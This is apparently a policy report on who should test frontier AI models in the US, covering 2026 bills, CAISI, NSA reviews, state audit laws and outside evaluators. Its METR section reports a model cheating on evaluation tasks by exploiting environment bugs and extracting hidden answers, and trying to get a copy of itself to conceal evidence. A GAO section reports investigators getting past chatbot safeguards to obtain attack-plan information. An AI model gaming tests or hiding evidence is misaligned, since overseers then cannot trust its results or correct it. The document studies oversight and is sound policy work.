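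Some of the criticism of the June draft came from Trahan's own party. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI, which Gottheimer co-chairs, declined to support it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws that are less strict. The new version would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

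### Putting CAISI into law

Obernolte also sponsors the bill to establish CAISI in statute. The House Science Committee's version would direct the centre to evaluate AI systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, look for security flaws, and help NIST develop voluntary standards. It would give the centre a secure legal footing, but not the authority to set a binding threshold.

The committee unanimously approved the bill, which would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, on 25 June. That is twice the centre's current budget. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would give CAISI slightly more funding than its British counterpart. He then withdrew the amendment, along with another that would have lifted a cap on hiring technical experts. Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also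 wanted more money but didn't want the dispute to endanger the bill.

Congress has to appropriate authorised funds separately before an agency can spend them. Even $20 million a year would be tiny compared with the NSA's reported spending on AI testing.

In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a larger role for CAISI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. CAISI would lead the development of compulsory requirements, and a permanent office elsewhere in the Commerce Department would enforce them. Companies whose models failed a review would lose access to government contracts. Even with a separate enforcer, developers might be less open with CAISI because they would know that the enforcer would receive the results.

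### Who could stop a model in an emergency

A threshold set before release can't deal with every danger, so several proposals add an emergency power. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Including internal use matters because a model can escape from a laboratory before anyone sells it.

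This standard is much harder to meet than the one in the export rules that Howard Lutnick used against Claude Fable 5. It would be hard to call a narrow jailbreak an imminent catastrophe if other models could match its results. But the bill would give a future secretary a clear legal basis for suspending a model, which Lutnick arguably lacked.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would give the job to the Department of Homeland Security instead. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. The homeland security secretary could order its use after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If Congress passed both bills, two departments could reach opposite conclusions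 about the same model.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would leave the final decision on suspending a model to a judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises an October Politico report on it. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and their models, and the developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce would be the only department that could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

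The draft limits this power to a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These figures would put part of the judgement about acceptable harm into the law, where voters could see it, instead of leaving it implicit in a benchmark score. But a risk threshold also needs a probability, since a 20% chance of killing 50 people is very different from a 0.1% chance, and a judge couldn't tell from "foreseeable" and "imminent" what probability is enough.

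Anthropic has an obvious interest in making a suspension harder because it lost its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Senator Warner's board

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed dividing the work between NIST and the NSA. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a measure in his July policy framework as a NIST-led process for testing models. But under the bill text he released that month, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), NIST would host a board that defines dangerous abilities, while the models themselves would go to the NSA.

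The board would include people chosen by the heads of NIST, Commerce, CISA, the NSA and Treasury, plus experts from outside the government. It would develop technical evaluations to determine which capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Members would decide by majority vote and elect a chair. They would announce meetings publicly and keep minutes, but could meet in private to discuss classified material. The commerce secretary would sponsor members for Top Secret clearances, and the director of national intelligence would make sure they got relevant information about threats.

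A developer would give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. The centre could test the model, let operators of critical infrastructure try it against their own systems, and send the developer advice, which the developer wouldn't have to follow. If the NSA ran out of time, the developer could release the model without the advice, as under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill.

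This is closer to the arrangement Congress chose for computer security in 1987 than Trump's order is. The NSA would contribute its knowledge and do the testing, but it couldn't decide alone what counted as dangerous. A NIST scientist could argue with an NSA official about the threshold in front of outside experts who had seen the same evidence.

The commerce secretary could control the board. The bill gives each agency "one or more" seats and sets no maximum, while the secretary appoints all the outside members. A secretary who added ten friendly experts would have a reliable majority. Some outside members must come from AI companies, and the bill bars members from votes that would directly and materially benefit their employers. A threshold affects every major developer, so it isn't clear whether an OpenAI employee could ever vote on one.

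The enforcement clause is also flawed. If a developer released a model without giving the NSA access, the attorney general would have to allow it seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before it faced a fine of at least $100,000 a day. But the daily fine would apply for as long as the model was available without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance". A company could therefore keep paying because the NSA was slow to write advice that the company could legally ignore. Congress could fix this in one sentence by tying the fine to the missing access.

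### Senator Cantwell's standards

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that would give NIST the authority to set safety standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and outside testers would examine these models continuously, and independent auditors would have to confirm before a model's release that its developer had met the standards, according to MeriTalk. Developers would have to give qualified testers the access they need.

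So NIST would set the cut-off, or something close to it, and the auditor would decide whether a particular model passed. That would be a big change for NIST, whose standards are normally voluntary. It would need many more AI experts and would have to defend its numbers against companies with a lot to lose. Cantwell also says the standards must change as the risks do, which could mean updating them several times a year.

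In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide says that testing whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while an outside organisation might be better at finding out whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test. NIST could still set the passing score for tests that these specialists ran.

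Cantwell's plan is still a set of principles. The aide said senators would have to work out enforcement, which could include civil or criminal penalties, as they turned the plan into a bill.

### The Energy Department or a new agency

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chose the Energy Department. Their bill, S. 2938, would create an evaluation programme there within 90 days of becoming law. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them, and those that didn't would pay at least $1 million a day, ten times Warner's minimum. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has included a section with closely matching headings in her own draft.

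The Department of Energy is a civilian department that already tests AI models in classified facilities, so choosing it would avoid having to pick between an open agency without access to secrets and a spy agency that has it. However, its experience with commercial models is mostly limited to nuclear risks, and it would need help from the NSA or CISA to keep up with foreign hackers.

Other lawmakers want to create a new agency. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Abdul El-Sayed, who has just won a Senate seat in Michigan, also wants an independent AI safety agency. An earlier bill, from 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department.

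A new agency would have no spying operations to protect and no duty to promote American technology, but it would start without staff, laboratories or relationships with developers. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the time needed to build these would prolong the pause, giving opponents of regulation a reason to get the agency running quickly and supporters of a long pause a reason to delay it.

### Who would hold each job

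The table covers the four proposals that go furthest in dividing up the work. Where a proposal is vague, the table gives the most likely reading.

| Job | Gottheimer–Lawler | FRONTIER Act | Warner | Cantwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Congress, then Commerce | Congress | Congress, then the board | NIST |
| Build the test | NSA | Developers and licensed assessors | The board and the NSA | NIST, with government and outside testers |
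| Set the cut-off | Commerce for entry, NSA for release | Developers | The board | NIST |
| Run the test | NSA | Developers and licensed assessors | NSA | Government and outside testers |
| Attach the consequence | NSA | Developers; Commerce in an emergency | Developers | Undecided |
| Check the work | No outside body named | Licensed assessors | Outside experts on the board, in part | Independent auditors |

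Lawmakers often favour the agencies that their own committees oversee. Gottheimer and Warner sit on intelligence committees, and both would send models to the NSA. Cantwell's committee oversees NIST, and Obernolte, who wants to strengthen CAISI, sits on the House Science Committee. They may trust the agencies they know best, but they would also gain influence if those agencies gained it.

At least one bill from the intelligence committees would give the NSA a role in AI security but no say over releases. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* reports that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly want the agency to write a guide to protecting AI models from theft. This would use the NSA's knowledge of foreign spies without requiring it to judge how much risk the public should accept.

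### The bills in December 2026

The CAISI bill has gone the furthest, but it has had no known House vote. The American AI Security Act is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties in mid-November, before news of Trahan's rewrite. The published text of Warner's bill still has blanks for its number and committee. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has had no known committee vote.

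All of these bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass them first. That is very unlikely in the time left, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

A separate Senate negotiation, which included the Republican leader, John Thune, looked more promising in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have made AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. But *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that the negotiators differed over how far to go, and senators left for the election campaign without advancing a bill.

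### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Congress will therefore be much more receptive to compulsory testing in January, and some of its advocates will run committees. Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee again, and Warner could lead the Intelligence Committee.

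Those numbers still aren't enough to pass a law over Trump's objections. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted. In September, ten House members, only three of them Republicans, asked their leaders to take up AI safety legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

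Trump would probably veto a compulsory review. His June order rules out using its testing section to create a licence, and in September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He might change his mind after a serious attack. Bullock points out that the administration spent months dismissing national security risks from AI before Mythos appeared, and that senior officials then considered a mandatory scheme like the Food and Drug Administration's.

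Committee chairs in the new majorities don't need the president's signature to subpoena the unpublished framework, call the NSA's director to a closed hearing, or ask whether the agency has designated any models. They can also find out whether it has enough staff for thorough reviews, which would be worth knowing before Congress gives it a 30-day deadline.

Democrats first have to decide who among them is in charge. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction. If the existing committees keep their current responsibilities, the Intelligence Committee will handle the NSA, Science will handle NIST, and a bill that divides the work between those agencies will have to pass both committees.

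Congress could avoid some of these obstacles by using spending bills or the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto over one clause. It could use them to raise CAISI's budget or require an unclassified report on the cyber threshold. Congress has legislated on AI testing this way before, giving the NSA's AI Security Center its statutory basis in an intelligence act attached to the defence bill for 2025. But the armed services and intelligence committees have the most influence over such bills, so it would be easier to give new duties to the NSA this way than to NIST.

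## Independent evaluators, auditors and federally funded research centers

A developer wants to sell its model and the NSA may want to use it, so neither is a neutral judge of how dangerous the model is. An outside organisation could run the test, or check someone else's, without also deciding how much risk to accept. Private evaluators already test models with developers' permission. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to give the NSA's testing to research centers the department already funds.

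### What METR could measure and publish

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own. It relies on donations and doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI provided the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

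METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

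| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR published all three estimates and said it didn't consider any of them robust. If a government had set a cut-off of 50 hours, the model would have been below it under the first rule, probably above it under the second, and far above it under the third. The range under the second rule is so wide that nobody could be confident of that result.

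How an evaluator should score cheating depends on the harm being tested for. A model that breaks into its own test environment has shown some of the skill needed for hacking, so a hacking test could reasonably count the attempt as a success. Counting the attempt as a failure makes more sense when the worry is that AI will automate research, because a model that fakes its results is much less useful for that. Whoever names the harm therefore has to tell the evaluator how to score cheating. The NSA's testers probably face the same choice, but outsiders can't see how they make it.

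METR still concluded that the model didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, it relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, but it meant that OpenAI supplied part of the evidence on whether its model met a threshold it had written itself.

OpenAI also had some control over what METR could publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. According to METR, both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR's conclusions did not change. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR warned readers not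 to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It had accepted similar terms when it tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR's frankness about these terms is a good reason to trust it. But a less scrupulous evaluator could accept them without saying so, and if a developer blocked a damning report, the public might never learn that the test took place.

### Evaluators inside the companies

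Testing a model just before its release may also become less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved quite openly, and OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these, because it suggested the company would also catch more dangerous tendencies. But if a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection.

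Embedded evaluators could have that access. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the company could notice if staff rewrote a threshold shortly before a launch, or stopped testing once they had a convenient result. METR, which saw mainly what OpenAI chose to send, would probably miss both.

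An embedded evaluator would also depend more on the company, which would control the building, the computers and perhaps the contract. The pledges are worth much more if the company can't choose the evaluator, end the arrangement after a bad report or veto publication.

Later that month, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor could check whether a company's controls work as claimed, but would still need a standard for what those controls should achieve. If the company writes that standard, the audit won't show whether the company accepts too much risk.

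As of early December, there was no known public confirmation that an embedded evaluator had started work under the September pledges, or that a company had appointed an auditor because of the accord. Two or three months is a short time to negotiate such sensitive access, so the lack of confirmation isn't evidence of bad faith. But neither promise has yet produced a finding that a developer's critics can cite.

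### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will require third-party audits of large AI developers, with the first due in 2028. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require such audits. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

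The legislature named the harm fairly precisely. The bill's engrossed text, the version that passed its first chamber, appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

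- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same figures for deaths and damage. The cyber clause might not cover a criminal who closely supervised a model throughout an attack, even though human hackers who use AI are one of the main reasons for having a cyber threshold.

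The developer then sets its own capability thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose such a risk, and publishes them in a safety framework. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for that framework, including the requirement to follow it. DLA Piper (2026) also describes the audit in the enacted law as a check on compliance with the section on frameworks.

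The law therefore gives developers an awkward incentive to promise less. Suppose a model finishes The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A developer that promised extra safeguards only after five completions can release the model without them and pass its audit. A developer that promised them after a single completion would break its own framework by doing the same, and might have to pay a penalty.

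The text limits this problem a little. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic made another change like its rewording of CB-2, and the change was material, an auditor could check that the company had explained it without having to decide whether the new threshold was too high.

Under the engrossed text, nobody accredits the auditors. The developer chooses and pays its own auditor, which must have demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

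A bad finding doesn't take a model off the market. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The attorney general can then sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the maximum EU fine would be at least €15 million. Bad publicity could easily cost more than the penalty, especially if customers and insurers start reading the reports.

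Congress could also replace much of this. If a federal law required equivalent audits, incident reports and protections, Illinois could let developers comply by following that law instead.

### California's rules for auditors

California has started by deciding who is fit to be an auditor, through two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that its governor approved on 9 September 2026.

The first of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so the auditors would design their own tests and the agency would consider whether they were competent to do so. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts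 of interest, poor security or misleading reports.

No developer has to hire one of these organisations. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have created an AI standards and safety commission and provided for assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Legislators removed the commission before the bill passed, and with it the part that might have led to a public threshold.

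The second law creates a register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the internal controls that a developer needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't audit their own work, or assign someone who in the previous 12 months was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company. Each report must describe what the auditor couldn't examine. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can meet several of the requirements by following their own professional rules.

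An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for a year after the audit. The final law bans job negotiations only while the audit is under way, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor gives its report to the company, with suggested fixes where appropriate, but neither California law blocks a release because of a bad finding.

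Illinois requires frontier developers to hire auditors but doesn't accredit them. California will vet auditors but doesn't, in these laws, require frontier developers to hire one. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She seems to have meant that more states would write audit rules that year, because the Illinois audits don't start until 2028.

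### Research centers as the NSA's testers

State auditors can't check the NSA's benchmark, because it is classified. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, published on 9 October 2026, would have federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) check it instead. These are private non-profit laboratories that work for US agencies under long-term contracts. Liu names four with AI and cybersecurity experience: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and do highly classified work.

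Liu's model is FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies approve commercial cloud services. An independent assessor examines a service's security and writes a report, then an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. The version for AI, set out in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), has five steps:

1. Treasury, the NSA and CISA write the classified benchmark, as they do now.
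2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns the work to a center, and the developer gives that center access directly.
3. The center tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps complete logs.
4. It sends the department a classified report with its methods, results and limitations. For each standard, it reports that the model exceeds the threshold, that it doesn't, or that the result is undetermined.
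5. The NSA's director uses the report to decide whether the model is covered.

The "undetermined" verdict is useful because it would let a center report doubt when its results resembled METR's, instead of choosing the scoring rule that gave a clear answer. The director could still overrule the center, but Congress could later compare the decision with the center's written report and ask for an explanation.

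Liu roughly estimates that the center would cost $30 million to $75 million in its first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The evaluations would take 20 to 30 staff-years for 15 to 30 models. That is about one staff-year or slightly more per model, or a team of 12 to 16 people for a month, which is plausible for a 30-day review. The computing budget is more doubtful, because if the NSA really is spending billions on testing, a center with a small fraction of that money might allow far fewer attempts per task and miss abilities the NSA would have found.

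### Whether the centers would be independent

Federally funded research centers would be independent of AI developers. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the companies whose models they would test. This is an advantage over the Illinois arrangement, in which the developer picks and pays the auditor.

The centers would be much less independent of the Defense Department, which would pay for the test, assign it and receive the report. The NSA sponsors one of the four, the center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A center that repeatedly told the NSA its benchmark was poor would be criticizing part of the department that renews its contract. Anthropic, which is suing the defense secretary, would have little reason to see one of his department's contractors as neutral.

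Liu admits the centers are "not perfectly insulated", but argues that they would still be a significant improvement because someone outside the director's office would produce the evidence. Liu is right, because a scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory has a professional reputation and an employer outside the NSA, and would find it harder to ignore a bad result than the director's own staff would.

Liu wants outsiders to catch the NSA's errors, but under the proposal the centers would mostly run the benchmark, not judge whether its tasks and cut-off make sense. If the tasks tested the wrong kind of hacking, a center could follow the instructions perfectly and still report a misleading score. Congress could fix this by asking a second center to review the benchmark itself each year.

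That reviewer could have a sponsor outside the Defense Department. The Energy Department sponsors several national laboratories as FFRDCs, and in 2014 NIST set up its own cybersecurity center, which MITRE runs. One of those laboratories or the NIST center would need access to the NSA's secrets, but it wouldn't have to criticise its own sponsor.

Liu considered giving the work to CAISI but rejected the idea, partly because CAISI has too little money and too few staff to finish reviews in 30 days. But the new scheme's first-year budget is three to seven and a half times CAISI's current budget. If the government can find that money for the centers, it could find it for CAISI. The better argument for the centers is that they already have classified facilities and staff with security clearances, which CAISI would need time to build up.

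### The Government Accountability Office's tests

Congress already has an auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that doesn't work for the president or AI companies. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the GAO published the results on 18 November, after a request from Senator Maggie Hassan.

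The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms resisted to some extent, for instance by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. They then assembled attack plans, which the GAO judged largely viable after research, expert consultations and the checks it could safely make. The GAO withheld its methods and didn't say which platform produced which result.

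These results are worrying, but they measure something different from the NSA's benchmark. The GAO tested whether ordinary users could get past the safeguards on public products, while a capability threshold mainly concerns what the underlying model can do. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. OpenAI reasonably asked the GAO where the details in the plans had come from. The GAO pointed to further information on its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack.

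The tests can't show which platform is safest either. There were too few trials, as the GAO agreed when Anthropic raised the point. Each platform also faced only one scenario, so a difference between two platforms might only reflect whether explosives or power grids were easier to ask about.

The GAO, Congress's own auditor, showed that it can test AI products without a developer's cooperation and publish an unwelcome result. Neither the six companies in the accord nor the NSA could veto it. The GAO could do something similar for the cyber threshold by having cleared staff examine the benchmark and the logs. The intelligence agencies have often resisted GAO audits, so Congress would probably have to order such a review explicitly. Hassan is about to chair the Senate's homeland security committee and plans an early hearing on AI risks, which would be a good place to ask for one.

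### Clearances, liability and inconsistent standards

Liu and Josh Gottheimer both object that outside evaluators generally lack security clearances. This objection is strong for tests that use secret software flaws, but much weaker for other tests. METR didn't need a clearance to discover that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats, and most publicly discussed cyber results come from unclassified tests.

The government could clear more evaluators, but clearance would restrict what they can publish. An evaluator with a non-disclosure agreement can negotiate with OpenAI about what to publish, and can publish anything based on public information. One who has seen the NSA's tasks would need the government's permission to discuss them and could be prosecuted for ignoring a refusal. If every good evaluator accepted those terms, the public would lose some of its best-informed critics. It would be better for some evaluators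 to work with classified information and others to remain free to publish.

Auditors and developers both worry about liability. If an auditor approves a model that later helps someone attack a hospital, the victims might sue the auditor. To protect itself, the auditor could fill its report with qualifications or refuse the work. A developer might avoid a voluntary audit because a critical report could become evidence against it. But if passing an audit gave developers immunity, they would look for the most lenient auditor.

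California's SB 813 is a sensible compromise on how much an audit should count in court. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court can consider the developer's audit if it followed a recognised standard, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Developers get some benefit from a proper audit and still have a reason to fix problems the auditor missed. Failing to meet one of the law's standards doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The law gives auditors no special protection from lawsuits, so insurers may decide how many firms enter the business.

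The last objection is that evaluators will apply different standards. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those come from fields such as accounting, and there is no agreed way to audit a frontier model's capability thresholds. California's verification organisations could each use different benchmarks, though the state aims to align its criteria with existing standards and will consult rival AI companies and safety experts. A developer that can choose its verification organisation will probably pick one whose test it expects to pass.

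A single government tester would prevent this kind of shopping among evaluators, but it could still be inconsistent, as METR got three very different answers from one set of test results. Several evaluators could reveal the disagreement if they all used the same published scoring rule and had to report the results under alternative rules. A public body would have to choose the shared rule before anyone ran the test. Otherwise, someone who wanted a particular answer could choose between 11.3 hours and 270 hours.
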